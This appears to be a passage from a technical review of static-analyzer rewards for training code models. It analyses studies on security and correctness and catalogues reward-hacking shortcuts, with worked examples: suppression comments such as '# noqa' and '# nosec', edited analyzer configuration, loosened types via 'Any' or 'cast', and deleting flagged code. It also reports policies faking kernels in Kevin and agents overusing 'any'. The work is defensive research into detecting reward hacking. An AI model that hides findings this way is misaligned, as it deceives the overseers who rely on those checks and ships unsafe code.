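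The hint experiments also show how unstable the results are. With the Pylint reward, revealing a random quarter of the solution gave 67.7% on HumanEval, and revealing a random half gave 40.4%. Ouyang and colleagues used only one random seed for each configuration. Because a modest change in the set-up can move the score by 27 points, a 13-point difference between two runs is weak evidence, and a 0.6-point difference on LiveCodeBench is almost no evidence.

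Dream-Coder gives even less support to the idea that Pylint teaches correctness. Its results on HumanEval and MBPP hardly depended on the reward. On LiveCodeBench, the Pylint version scored 4.0%, about half the score of the version rewarded for extractable code. Adding Pylint to a mixture of extractability, syntax and test rewards lowered the score from 9.3% to 3.9%. But when the mixture also rewarded similarity to a reference solution, adding Pylint raised the score from 9.3% to 11.1%. This reversal could reflect a real interaction between the rewards or just the noise of single runs.

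The scores are also somewhat hard to interpret. Ouyang and colleagues say they sampled three programs for each task and counted the task as solved only if all three passed, which rewards consistency. If one model solved each task with a probability of 80% and another with 88%, and the attempts were independent, they would score about 51% and 68%. A modest difference in reliability would therefore look like a large difference in ability.

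However, the published figures don't seem to follow that rule. HumanEval has 164 tasks, so under that rule each score should be a whole number of tasks out of 164. DiffuCoder's 53.9% doesn't fit, since 88 tasks would give 53.7% and 89 would give 54.3%. All the HumanEval scores do fit a whole number out of 492, the total number of sampled programs, so they are probably the share of individual programs that passed. If so, the rule doesn't exaggerate the gap on HumanEval, but the scores also don't show how consistent the models were.

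### A linter reward for every token

If the problem is too little feedback, a training system could also use more of the detail in the linter's report. *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards* (2026) describes a version of PPO that does this. In the standard set-up, the program's score is given at the last token. Earlier tokens receive only a term that keeps the policy close to the original model, and the critic has to estimate which of them contributed to the score.

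The new framework adds two rewards to each token, one from a grammar check that flags tokens that break the language's rules and one from Ruff's findings. Developers can add further rewards for a particular kind of program, such as one from a simulator that runs code for robots.

As with BoT-GRPO, the policy should learn more quickly which part of a program to change, but only for faults that the tools can detect. Training still needs a simulator or a test to catch programs that pass the tools' checks but do the wrong thing.

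### Correctness when tests are part of the reward

Most training runs add the analyzer's score to the reward from tests. The relevant comparison is therefore between training with the test reward alone and training with both, and the results are mixed.

On APPS+, adding mypy to the test-based reward hardly changed the correctness of Yao and colleagues' two larger models. The 0.5B model improved from 25.1% to 30.6%, a gain of 29 tasks, which is about the smallest gain that would be unlikely to arise by chance. A type checker may help weak models most, since more of their failures are likely to come from basic mistakes it can detect.

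Robeyns and Aitchison's smallest model, OLMo, instead scored more than a quarter lower on correctness than its control. Their conclusion that quality improved without any loss of correctness is therefore true for only two of the three models. They don't report repeated training runs, so Qwen's gain and OLMo's loss could both be partly luck.

The results for Kadam's two Gemma models also differed on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests. With one attempt per task, one model scored 3.7 percentage points higher after training with the combined reward, which was within the margin of error. All three fine-tuned versions of the other model, including the one trained with the combined reward, scored between 7.7 and 10.6 points lower than the original. But the original had solved 96% of the tasks, and some of them may have been in its training data. On contest problems from after the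 models' training data ended, none of the fine-tuned versions differed measurably from the original, although the test could have missed a change of less than about six points.

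## Clearing a finding without fixing it

A finding can disappear from an analyzer's report while the fault stays in the program. A policy could earn the quality reward by adding a comment that suppresses the finding, weakening the type information the analyzer relies on, or deleting the code it flags. The program can still pass its tests, so these shortcuts are harder to catch than submitting an empty file.

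The analyzers' own options show which shortcuts are possible, and studies of generated code show that models take some of them. This evidence does not establish whether a policy learns them from an analyzer's reward. Suppression comments do not appear to have emerged in any published training run.

### Suppression comments

Most analyzers let programmers silence a finding with a comment on the line it refers to. The three faults in `count_orders` are on these lines:

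```
limit = 100
query = "SELECT id FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name + "'"
return len(rows)
```

Three comments are enough to hide them:

```
limit = 100  # noqa: F841
query = "SELECT id FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name + "'"  # nosec B608
return len(rows)  # type: ignore[return-value]
```

Ruff no longer reports the unused variable, Bandit no longer reports the query, and mypy no longer reports the return value. The program runs as before, so a visitor can still inject SQL. With the severity weights of Robeyns and Aitchison, hiding the first two findings would raise the quality reward from 0.22 to 1, as much as fixing both faults. Giving the quality reward only to code that passes its tests doesn't help, because a comment can't change the result of a test.

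| Analyzer | Comment that silences one finding | How to cancel it |
|---|---|---|
| Pylint | `# pylint: disable=unused-variable` | no option; remove the comment first |
| Ruff | `# noqa: F841` | `--ignore-noqa` |
| mypy | `# type: ignore[return-value]` | no option; remove the comment first |
| Bandit | `# nosec B608` | `--ignore-nosec` |
| ESLint (for JavaScript) | `// eslint-disable-line no-unused-vars` | `--no-inline-config` |
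| CodeQL | `# codeql[py/sql-injection]` on the line above | no effect unless the user also runs a suppression query |

Some comments suppress findings across a whole file, such as `# ruff: noqa`, `# mypy: ignore-errors` and `# pylint: skip-file`. These are the most worrying for training because the same line at the top of the file would silence the tool on every task, while fixing the code requires the policy to learn a different repair for each kind of fault.

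Ruff, Bandit and ESLint each have a single option that makes them ignore suppression comments. For Pylint and mypy, the training system can delete all comments from the copy of the program that the analyzer reads. It should use Python's own tokenizer, since a simple text search would also damage strings that contain a `#`. Deleting comments has minor drawbacks, since rules about comments stop working and older code that declares types in comments loses those types. Pylint can also report each suppressed message, but only as an informational message, which its default score doesn't count.

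Deleting comments doesn't remove every way of switching off a check. Python's `@no_type_check` decorator tells type checkers to skip a function. Mypy also ignores code under `if not TYPE_CHECKING:`, because it treats the constant `TYPE_CHECKING` as true, although it is false at runtime. A training system that uses mypy would have to search for these constructions separately.

### When people suppress findings

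Programmers often have good reasons to suppress a tool's warnings. In *Quieting the Static*, Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis (2023) studied open-source Java projects that use the analyzer FindBugs or its successor SpotBugs. They sampled 340 suppressions in source code and 368 in configuration files, and worked out the reason for each.

| Reason | In source code | In configuration files |
|---|---|---|
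| Unactionable: the code needed no change | 61% | 68% |
| Technical debt: a real problem left unfixed | 34% | 27% |
| False positive: the tool was wrong | 4% | 5% |

In the largest group of "unactionable" findings, the tool matched a pattern correctly but relied on an assumption that didn't hold in that program. For example, FindBugs reports a Java class that defines its own `equals` method without a matching `hashCode` method. This causes trouble if the program puts such objects in a hash table, but may be harmless otherwise.

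About two thirds of the suppressions were therefore legitimate, and a training system that ignored or penalised all of them would often push the policy to change code that was fine. In the lock-file example from PurpCode, a programmer could keep the file open and suppress CodeGuru's finding, but a policy that can't use suppressions has to either give up the reward or break the program.

The proportions would probably be different in training exercises. Of the suppressions in source code, 16% concerned testing and 11% concerned code outside the scope of the analysis, such as automatically generated files. A task that asks for one function has no tests or out-of-scope code. But 34% came from wrong assumptions by the tool, which can happen in a program of any size.

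A compromise would be to give each suppression a small penalty, lower than the penalty for the finding. With the invented values from earlier, the penalty for a medium finding is 0.25. If the penalty for a suppression is 0.05, the policy gains 0.20 by silencing a medium finding, whether or not the finding is right. The penalty can't separate legitimate suppressions from the rest, because the reward doesn't depend on the reason for them.

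A better approach is to ignore all suppressions and switch off the rules that most often produce unactionable findings. Liargkovas and colleagues found that a small number of rules accounted for most suppressions, so removing a few might be enough. However, the analyzer then misses the real faults those rules would have found.

If the training system ignores suppressions when the policy edits an existing project, all the findings that the project's programmers had silenced would reappear and lower the reward for code the policy never touched. To avoid this, the system could run the analyzer before and after the edit and count only new findings. It would need to match the two reports by more than line number, because inserting a line at the top of a file moves every finding below it.

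### Edited configuration files

A policy that works as an agent in a project can usually edit the analyzer's settings as well as the code. Suppose a project's `pyproject.toml` file tells Ruff to apply two groups of rules:

```
[tool.ruff.lint]
select = ["F", "S"]
```

The agent could add four lines:

```
[tool.ruff.lint]
select = ["F", "S"]
ignore = ["F841", "S608"]

[tool.mypy]
ignore_errors = true
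```

Ruff then stops reporting unused variables and suspicious SQL strings anywhere in the project, and mypy stops reporting errors altogether. The source code hasn't changed, so deleting its comments doesn't bring the reports back.

The countermeasure is to run the tools with settings the agent can't change. Ruff's `--isolated` option ignores all configuration files, while mypy's `--config-file` and Pylint's `--rcfile` can load a file stored elsewhere. But a project's settings also contain legitimate choices, such as its maximum line length or a plugin that mypy needs to check code that uses a particular library. Replacing them with a standard configuration would produce findings that the project's programmers would never see.

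The training system can avoid most of this by using a copy of the project's settings from before the agent started. This fails only when the task requires new settings, such as when the agent must add a library that needs its own plugin.

Even with fixed settings, the agent may be able to choose which code the analyzer reads. Many projects exclude some folders, such as those for generated code, and an agent could put its new function there. It could also add a `.pyi` interface file, which lists a module's functions and types without their bodies. When mypy searches a folder and finds both a `.py` and a `.pyi` file for a module, it checks only the `.pyi` file. Passing the analyzer an explicit list of the files the agent changed prevents both.

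### Loosened types

A type checker compares what the code does with what its types promise, so a policy can remove a contradiction by promising less. In `count_orders`, the contradiction is between the annotation and the last line:

```
def count_orders() -> str:
    ...
    return len(rows)
```

The honest repair is to write `-> int`. Three other changes also satisfy mypy's default configuration:

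| Change | Why mypy accepts it | How to report it |
|---|---|---|
| `def count_orders():` | mypy doesn't check the body of a function without annotations | `--disallow-untyped-defs` |
| `def count_orders() -> Any:` | every value is compatible with `Any` | `--disallow-any-explicit` |
| `return cast(str, len(rows))` | mypy believes the cast without checking it | no mypy option; a linter can ban `cast` |

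None of these changes affects the tests. At runtime, `cast` returns its integer argument unchanged, although it looks like a conversion.

The damage appears in the code that calls the function. If another programmer writes `count_orders().upper()`, the program will crash, because an integer has no `upper` method. Mypy would report the mistake with the annotation `-> int`, but not with `-> Any` or the cast. With the cast, mypy also rejects `count_orders() + 1`, which works, so the cast is worse than having no type information.

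Mypy's `--strict` option covers only the first row of the table. It requires annotations and checks the body of every function, but it still accepts an explicit `Any`. The training system has to add `--disallow-any-explicit` separately and ban casts another way, for example by configuring Ruff to report any use of `typing.cast`.

These rules also have a drawback. Some values, such as the contents of a file that a user uploads, have no type that a programmer can know in advance. Casts are sometimes the only way to give mypy correct type information that it can't infer. In those cases, the policy would have to write extra checks, which can make the code safer but also longer.

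Even the strictest options leave a loophole. In Python every value is an `object`, so mypy accepts `def count_orders() -> object:` under all of them. This type is much less dangerous than `Any`, because mypy then reports almost anything a caller tries to do with the result. But in a self-contained exercise there is no caller. The training system could supply one:

```
total: int = count_orders()
```

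Mypy now reports an error if the function's declared return type is `object` or a string. This works like a unit test for the annotation. It requires a known correct type for each task, which the training system could often take from a reference solution.

### `Any` in generated code

Language models do use `Any` to get past difficult types. In *Automated Type Annotation in Python Using Large Language Models*, Bharti, Kumar and colleagues (2025) asked four OpenAI models to add annotations to 6,000 pieces of Python code. Mypy checked each result, and the model got up to ten attempts to correct the errors. When the code was unfamiliar, the models sometimes fell back on very broad types. In one published example, the function takes an `Any` and returns a `Dict[Any, Any]`, a dictionary whose keys and values can be of any type. The study's mypy command allows this.

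For GPT-4.1-mini, 88.6% of the annotated programs had no mypy errors, but only 70.5% of the annotations were identical to the original programmers' annotations. One figure is a share of programs and the other a share of annotations, and an annotation can differ from the original without being wrong. Still, a clean mypy report was a weak sign that a model had found the right types. Bharti and colleagues suggest searching the results for `Any` and sending those annotations back to the model for repair.

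Coding agents also loosen types in real projects. In *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle (2026) compared 545 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) from coding agents with 269 from people. All of them involved types in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with static types. Agents added the keyword `any`, which works much like Python's `Any`, 2.16 times per pull request on average, compared with 0.24 for people. Agents also wrote more type assertions, which resemble Python's casts, and more non-null assertions, which tell the compiler that a value is never missing.

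The ninefold difference is less dramatic than it looks. The standardised effect size is only 0.32, which implies a standard deviation of about six additions per pull request. A few pull requests with very many additions probably account for much of the average. The agents also used more of every advanced type feature that Lee and colleagues counted, including the safe ones. Because the counts are per pull request, this could simply mean that the agents' changes were larger. Results also varied by agent, and GitHub Copilot removed `any` more often than it added it.

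Lee and colleagues conclude that agents put successful compilation ahead of sound types. This is plausible, but the counts can't show why an agent wrote `any`, and the study didn't count suppression comments.

They also worry that such code gets through review easily, because projects accepted 45.8% of the agents' pull requests and only 25.3% of the people's. But reviewers appear to have been harder on the agents, since projects rejected 42.6% of the agents' pull requests and 2.6% of the people's. If the rest were still undecided, projects accepted about 52% of the agents' decided pull requests and 91% of the people's.

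### Deleted and bypassed logic

The third shortcut changes what the program does. Suppose the web shop has a function that cancels an order and records the customer's reason:

```
def cancel_order(db, order_id, reason):
    db.execute("DELETE FROM orders WHERE id = ?", (order_id,))
    db.execute("INSERT INTO log VALUES ('" + reason + "')")
```

Bandit reports the last line, because it builds a query by concatenation. The right repair is a query parameter, as on the line above it. But the policy could also delete the line:

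```
def cancel_order(db, order_id, reason):
    db.execute("DELETE FROM orders WHERE id = ?", (order_id,))
```

The change clears the finding, but the shop no longer records why customers cancel. A unit test that cancels order 7 and checks that it no longer exists passes on both versions. Programmers writing tests for a function's main purpose can easily overlook a log entry, a confirmation email or the handling of a rare error. These side tasks often involve databases, files and calls to other programs, where security scanners report many of their findings.

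Deleting the line may trigger a warning from a second analyzer. Pylint reports that `reason` is unused, so the deletion replaces a security finding with a style warning. The policy could remove that warning too by adding the meaningless statement `_ = reason`.

An early return can have the same effect as deletion. If the policy puts `return` before the flagged line, the program never reaches that line, so an analyzer that follows execution paths has no dangerous path to report. Bandit would still report the line because it doesn't check whether the code can run.

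Catching an exception can also clear a finding. In this example, the programmer has misspelled `address`:

```
class Customer:
    def __init__(self):
        self.address = "unknown"

def label():
    return Customer().adress
```

Pylint reports an error, because the class has no attribute with that name. The policy could rewrite the function like this:

```
def label():
    try:
        return Customer().adress
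    except AttributeError:
        return ""
```

Pylint now drops the error because the code looks as if the programmer expects the attribute to be missing sometimes. The function no longer crashes, but it returns an empty label for every customer. A type checker would still report the misspelling if the function had annotations.

### Detecting lost behaviour

The obvious countermeasure is better tests. A training system can find the gaps by deleting each flagged statement and rerunning the tests. If they all still pass, they would not catch a model that deleted the statement instead of repairing it, and the system could withhold the quality reward for that finding until someone writes a test for the missing behaviour. This requires one extra test run per finding, plus the work of writing new tests.

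Another option is to run the original and edited programs on many inputs and compare their return values and the resulting database contents. This requires an original program, so it suits repair tasks better than writing new code. The comparison must also exclude inputs where the behaviour should change. For example, a correct repair of `cancel_order` treats a malicious reason differently from the original, and an automatic comparison would otherwise count that difference as a fault.

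A language model could also review the program. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tests how well models detect reward hacking in general. Its benchmark, TRACE, has 517 artificial records of coding sessions, 268 of which contain a hack. The 54 categories of hack include removing branches that no test reaches and leaving out error handling that no test checks, both close to the deletion in `cancel_order`. No category covers suppression comments, edited analyzer settings or loosened types. The nearest is "type hint gaming", which means adding elaborate annotations to make code look better.

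The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it judged one session at a time and 63% when it could compare several. These are F1 scores averaged over sessions with and without a hack, not the share of hacks found. The models did much better on mechanical hacks, such as edited tests, than on those that require understanding what the user wanted. They often dismissed poor solutions as ordinary bad engineering. A reviewer model might therefore struggle where it would be most useful, since a text search can already find suppression comments.

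The improvement from comparing sessions suggests that such a reviewer should look at all the programs in a GRPO group together. If seven versions of `cancel_order` write to the log and the eighth doesn't, the missing line is easier to notice. But the comparison stops working once the model has learned to delete the line in most of the group's programs, and every review adds to the cost of training.

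### How methods for secure code lose functionality

The best measurements of deleted logic are in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025). The study tested four methods meant to make generated code safer, none of which uses reinforcement learning. SVEN and SafeCoder, which Yao and colleagues also tried, fine-tune the model. CodeGuard+ steers the choice of tokens while the model writes. PromSec revises the prompt until Bandit reports nothing, so it comes closest to optimising an analyzer's score.

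Earlier evaluations had mostly measured security on one set of tasks and correctness on another. Dai and colleagues measured both on the same programs, using unit tests and three security scanners. On BigCodeBench, a collection of 1,140 Python tasks, PromSec raised the share of GPT-3.5-Turbo's programs without Bandit findings from 75% to 85%. But the share that passed all their tests fell from 51% to 32%, and the share that passed the tests and all three scanners fell from 32% to 24%. With GPT-4o, correctness fell from 60% to 46% and Bandit's results didn't improve.

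Dai and colleagues then looked at working programs with a reported vulnerability that were no longer flagged, but also stopped working, after a method was applied. They inspected these cases by hand for DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite. The numbers below are calculated from their published percentages, which imply that the original model wrote 146 working programs with findings.

| Method | Became clean but broken, out of 146 | Of these, flagged code removed |
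|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 69 | 52 |
| SafeCoder | 20 | 12 |
| CodeGuard+ | 31 | 21 |
| PromSec | 63 | 58 |

In most of these cases, the finding disappeared because the code that caused it was gone. In one example, the original program created a set of files and let an attacker choose a folder outside the permitted one. With CodeGuard+, the model wrote only the imports and the first line of the function. A security benchmark without unit tests would count this incomplete program as a success.

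The methods also broke working programs that had no findings to remove. The same model originally wrote 222 programs that were working and clean, again according to the published percentages. SVEN turned 132 of these into clean programs that failed their tests, and PromSec did the same to 155. Much of the lost functionality is therefore unrelated to any particular vulnerability. The methods seem to have made the model more likely to write incomplete programs in general, which omitted flagged code along with other code.

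The size of the effect depends heavily on the model and the method. With Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, PromSec turned 36% of the working programs that had findings into broken programs with no findings, while SafeCoder and CodeGuard+ did this to only about 1%.

More recent comparisons have found the same conflict. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods with reworded and misleading prompts, and reports that 37% to 60% of the programs that counted as secure didn't work. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) gave four open models information about the vulnerabilities relevant to each task, and on average their code became more secure but less often correct. These results show that models can appear safer by doing less, but the results come from fine-tuning and prompting. A policy whose reward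 includes good tests would lose reward for most of the broken programs.

### What policies have learned in training

Direct evidence from training with analyzer rewards covers only shortcuts cruder than suppression comments. Yao and colleagues saw their model write empty files, and PurpCode reports answers without code. The lack of reports about suppression comments is only weak evidence that models don't learn them, because a researcher who looks only at the analyzer's score would see an improvement and have no reason to investigate.

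Suppression might not emerge in small experiments, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the policy already writes at least occasionally, and models probably don't often add `# noqa` to a short exercise. But a low rate could be enough. If the policy adds an effective suppression comment to one program in 1,000, and training samples eight programs for each of 2,000 tasks, one pass through the tasks would produce about 16 such programs. If all eight programs for a task pass their tests and only the one with the comment is clean, GRPO gives that program an advantage of +2.65 under an all-or-nothing quality reward. Agents in real projects may start from a higher rate, since the surrounding code often contains such comments.

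A rare shortcut can quickly take over training, as *Kevin* (2025) shows with a different kind of reward. The paper describes a model trained to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors, as faster replacements for PyTorch operations. In early experiments with a smaller model, the policy often called the original PyTorch version instead of writing its own, sometimes copying it directly and sometimes wrapping it in a `try` statement. According to *Kevin*, the weak model rarely wrote a correct kernel, so the fake ones were probably the only programs in their group that earned any reward, and GRPO-style scaling magnified their advantage. An analyzer reward could have the same effect on tasks where the policy rarely makes a real repair.

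The developers switched to a more capable model, which reduced the problem but didn't end it. On harder tasks, the new model optimised the simple operations and left the computationally intensive ones in PyTorch. The developers then gave a reward of 0 to any answer that used PyTorch's functional operators. A ban on suppression comments would work in much the same way, and it too would stop only the shortcuts that someone has thought of.

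Researchers could easily check for suppression after any training run by analyzing the final programs twice, once normally and once with all comments removed and the original settings restored. If the number of findings rises sharply the second time, the policy has learned to hide them. Comparing how often `Any` and `cast` appear in programs from before and after training would help detect loosened types. Deleted logic is the hardest of the three to measure because it requires tests for behaviour that the training tests left out.

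## Flaws the analyzer misses, and rewards that rise while security does not

When an analyzer has no rule for a flaw, or can't trace the data that leads to it, unsafe code earns the full quality reward without the policy having to hide the flaw. The damage depends on how often the analyzer misses flaws and whether the policy can learn which ones it misses.

### How much a clean report is worth

Le, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, measured CodeQL's errors on CWEval. The benchmark has 119 tasks in five languages, with tests that attack each program as well as checking that it works. Three GPT-5 models wrote the programs. CodeQL flagged 33.6% of the insecure cases and wrongly flagged 18.0% of the secure ones. (The second figure may be too harsh, because a correct finding about a flaw that the tests don't attack counts as a false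 alarm.)

An all-or-nothing reward based on CodeQL would go to secure code 82.05% of the time and to insecure code 66.42% of the time, a gap of only 15.6 points. If a group contains one secure and one insecure program, and CodeQL's errors on them are independent, the secure program gets the higher reward in about 28% of cases, the insecure one does in about 12%, and they tie in the other 60% or so.

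An analyzer gives the same program the same report every time, so the 66.42% is an average over flaws that it always reports and flaws that it always misses. If these errors were random instead, the small gap would be enough, because secure code would still earn a higher reward on average and the policy would only need more rollouts to learn this.

Imagine that the policy knows three ways to write the web shop's query:

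| Version | Safe? | Analyzer's report | Quality reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| query parameter | yes | clean | 1 |
| concatenated text, sent to `cursor.execute` | no | finding | 0 |
| concatenated text, sent through a library the analyzer has no model of | no | clean | 1 |

Training makes the middle version rarer and the other two more common. Once the middle version is gone, the quality reward no longer distinguishes safe queries from unsafe ones.

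CodeQL's error rates give a rough idea of how little training against it might improve security. Its overall accuracy of 56.7% implies that about 52% of the cases were insecure. If training removed the programs that CodeQL flags and kept the rest in their original proportions, the share of clean reports would rise from 74% to 100%, but the share of secure programs would rise only from 48% to 53%.

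The result can be even worse if the analyzer rates both versions clean but the unsafe one earns a higher test reward. If the version with the query parameter passes 80% of the tests on average, and the unsafe version passes 90% because the policy makes fewer mistakes writing it, they earn 0.90 and 0.95 when the analyzer and test rewards have equal weights. Training then moves the policy towards the unsafe version.

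Overoptimization is researchers' term for when continued training raises the reward while a held-out measure (one the reward doesn't use) stalls or falls. Error rates measured before training can't predict how far it will go, because training changes which programs the policy writes.

### Why published error rates differ

*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) compares analyzers' findings with independent judgements of the same programs, and the results depend heavily on the benchmark. In one comparison, 62% to 87% of the working programs failed a security test, but the analyzers flagged only 4% to 6% of them. In another, the analyzers flagged 76% to 90% of all working programs. Of the flagged programs, 48% to 61% were insecure, compared with 46% to 58% of all the programs, so a finding barely changed the likelihood that a program was insecure.

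CodeQL did much better in *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation*, where it agreed with manual inspection on 37 of 40 programs. Its queries targeted the weakness in each task, and GitHub's CodeQL team had already fixed two errors found in an earlier inspection. The published recall, or share of flaws found, was 90.5%.

That recall would probably be lower on ordinary output, where CodeQL is likely to flag fewer than half of the programs. Of the 20 inspected programs with findings, one was a false positive, and of the 20 without, two had a flaw. If the same rates held for 1,000 programs of which CodeQL flagged 100, it would find 95 flaws and miss 90, a recall of 51% even though 95% of its reports would be correct.

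### Judging programs by attacking them

Le and colleagues propose a different source of reward called FALCON, which runs attacks on the program and inspects what happens. A language model, the attacker, writes short scripts (probes) that each call a function with a malicious input. For `count_orders`, a probe might fill a test database with orders, send `x' OR '1'='1` as the customer's name, and record the result. The probe doesn't specify the right answer or determine whether the program is secure.

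The attacker can produce misleading evidence. For example, a probe might open a secret file itself and print the contents, making it look as if the program leaked them. FALCON rejects probes that replace the function under attack or carry out the dangerous operation themselves. It also checks the record of the run to confirm that the function caused the suspicious event. In tests on real code repositories, these checks rejected 11% of about 24,500 probes.

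A verifier then judges the record in up to three stages:

1. If the program crashed with a memory error, it is insecure.
2. Otherwise, 21 hand-written detectors look for signs of a successful attack. The SQL detector checks whether the malicious text became part of the query itself or arrived separately as a parameter.
3. If the case is still unclear, a language model reads the record and decides.

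The SQL detector examines the query the program sends, so how the program built the text doesn't matter. A library that CodeQL doesn't model would not hide the injection. But the probe has to run the dangerous line. If `count_orders` used concatenation only for customers with more than 1,000 orders, a probe with a small test database would miss it.

When Le and colleagues gave the verifier's first two stages CWEval's own attack inputs, those stages detected 97.4% of the insecure cases and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the secure ones. Comparing these results with CodeQL's far worse figures is uneven because CodeQL had to find each flaw from the code alone, while the verifier only had to detect the effects of an attack already written.

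### Training with six different rewards

The main experiment tested whether these differences matter in training. Le and colleagues trained the 3 and 7 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder with GRPO on SecCodePLT+, the security dataset of Yao and colleagues. As in REAL, the reward was the average of a test term and a security term. The test term stayed the same, while the security term came from REAL's detector, FALCON, a learned model called SecCodePRM, or the average of two of these. Each policy saw the 655 training tasks 50 times and wrote eight programs per task each time, for a total of about 262,000 programs. Le and colleagues ran every configuration with three random seeds.

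They measured the joint pass rate on 164 other tasks, using the dataset's unit tests and safety tests. No reward used these safety tests, so this is the independent check missing from Yao and colleagues' own results.

| Source of the security term | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| REAL's detector | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| SecCodePRM | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| REAL's detector and SecCodePRM | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| FALCON | 49.3% | 68.7% |
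| FALCON and REAL's detector | 57.3% | 70.9% |
| FALCON and SecCodePRM | 52.0% | 77.3% |

Training reward rose for every policy. But when REAL's detector or SecCodePRM was the only reward, the 3B policy's held-out joint pass rate eventually fell while its reward kept rising. With the larger model, both rewards still led to worse results than FALCON.

At 7B, REAL's detector and FALCON differ by 11.6 points, or about 19 tasks. Adding the detector to FALCON gained only another 2.2 points at that size, fewer than four tasks, but 8 points at 3B. The analyzer was therefore a poor security reward by itself but sometimes a useful supplement.

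Yao and colleagues' trained models had joint pass rates of 60% at 3B and 62% at 7B when the detector also did the grading. Le and colleagues' models had rates of 39% and 57% when graded with safety tests. Those models were trained with GRPO instead of PPO, so the drop can't be attributed entirely to the grading, but it does suggest that the detector's clean reports overstated the smaller model's security.

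### Is the decline really overoptimization?

Le and colleagues describe the decline at 3B as consistent with overoptimization, but ordinary overfitting could cause a similar decline. Over 50 passes through the same 655 tasks, a policy may memorise high-reward solutions and then do worse on new tasks, without exploiting any gap in the detector.

The FALCON policies trained on the same tasks for just as long and reached higher scores, so memorisation alone is an unlikely explanation. Running REAL's detector on the programs for the held-out tasks would test this directly. If the share of clean reports rises there while the safety tests get worse, the policy has learned something general about satisfying the detector. If the share falls too, overfitting is more likely.

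The joint pass rate can fall because programs become less secure or because they stop working. Separate curves for the unit tests and safety tests would show which happened.

The policies trained with FALCON also stayed closer to the original model. Le and colleagues measured this with the KL divergence, which increases as the two models' token probabilities move apart. This result fits the idea that the other rewards pushed the policy further from the original model without making its code more secure, though a small divergence doesn't prove that the code is good.

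### Why averaging two proxies did not help

*SecCodePRM* (Yu, Mangal and colleagues, 2026) trains a process reward model, which scores a program step by step instead of only at the end. The training data consists mostly of pairs of vulnerable functions and their repaired versions. The paper divides each function into blocks and labels a block vulnerable if the repair changed it. Some labels came from static analyzers such as CodeQL.

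For each block t, the model estimates the probability that the code is safe and subtracts the probability that it is vulnerable. The result, r_t, lies between −1 and 1. To score the whole program, Yu and colleagues use a weighted average:

`R = Σ w_t · r_t,   w_t = exp(−r_t/τ) / Σ exp(−r_j/τ)`

The constant τ controls how much the riskiest blocks dominate. For blocks with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and −0.8, the ordinary average is 0.33. With τ set to 0.5 for illustration, R is −0.69 because the dangerous block outweighs the two safe ones.

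This avoids one way of diluting a flaw, but the model can still learn to identify vulnerable code by the wrong features. Yu and colleagues excluded two datasets in which vulnerable examples were up to three times as long as secure ones, because a model could have learned to judge code by its length. Their results also vary widely between tests. They report an F1 score of 0.59 on complete programs from the PreciseBugs collection, but a perfect score on partial programs from the same collection.

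Yu and colleagues suggested SecCodePRM as a reward for reinforcement learning, but they tested it by using it to choose between candidates during generation. On CWEval, this raised the share of programs that were both working and secure by 13 points. That gain doesn't contradict SecCodePRM's poor result in training, because training can gradually shift the policy to programs that SecCodePRM scores too highly, while choosing between candidates doesn't change the kinds of programs the generator writes.

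Averaging SecCodePRM with REAL's detector gave almost the same results as the detector alone. Averaging helps only when one reward catches flaws that the other misses. Both of these score code without running it, and a program whose flaws they both miss still gets a full security score. If a probe triggers a flaw that REAL's detector misses, averaging the detector with FALCON gives a security score of 0.5 instead of 1. The total reward falls by 0.25, and the policy can earn more by repairing the program.

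The analyzer can help FALCON in return by reporting a dangerous path that no probe has triggered. This may explain why the combinations did better than FALCON alone. Le and colleagues did not count which flaws each method caught during training, so this explanation is untested.

### FALCON's limits

FALCON can find a flaw only if the attacker writes an input that triggers it. When GPT-5.4 attacked programs it had written for CWEval, one probe per task exposed a violation on 20% of the tasks, and 10 to 20 probes per task exposed one on 40%. A weaker attacker, GPT-OSS-20B, never exposed violations on more than 17% of the tasks, even when asked for more probes.

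Le and colleagues used a small attacker, Qwen3-8B, for the training experiment. It wrote one fixed set of probes per task after seeing the original model's solutions, because writing new probes at every step would have taken too much compute. A policy could learn to resist these attacks and remain vulnerable to others. The gains on the held-out tasks show that the policy learned more than this, but the risk of overfitting to the probes grows with longer training.

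The reward rule is also generous, because the security term is 0 only if a probe causes a violation that one of the first two stages detects. Otherwise it is 1, even if every probe failed to run. Le and colleagues chose this rule to avoid punishing correct code, but it gives a clean stub the full security score, as an analyzer would, and leaves only the unit tests to discourage stubs.

The detectors also miss some flaws. Le and colleagues wrote them by hand from the CWE descriptions, without consulting the benchmark's tests, and a flaw that no detector covers does not affect the reward. FALCON's errors may resemble those of the held-out measure, since both rely on attacks that someone thought to write, and this would make its results look somewhat better than they are.

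The experiment has a common weakness, which is that the researchers compared their own method with rivals, REAL and SecCodePRM, that they ran themselves. They used the same training settings for every reward, which is fair in one sense, but other settings might have suited the rivals better. For example, stopping the 3B policies earlier would have avoided their decline. A replication by another group would make the ranking much more convincing.

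### Four sources of feedback for repairs

Le and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used feedback to revise programs without training the model. GPT-5.4-mini worked on the CWEval tasks with up to five rounds of feedback from a single source. They compared FALCON and CodeQL with two methods that rely entirely on language models. One had a model judge the source code, and the other had it write security tests along with the outputs it expected.

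| Source of feedback | Change in share it considered secure | Change in joint pass rate on hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON | +33.3 points | +25.2 points |
| CodeQL | +5.0 points | +6.7 points |
| Language model judging the code | +16.0 points | 0 |
| Language model writing tests | +11.8 points | −1.7 points |

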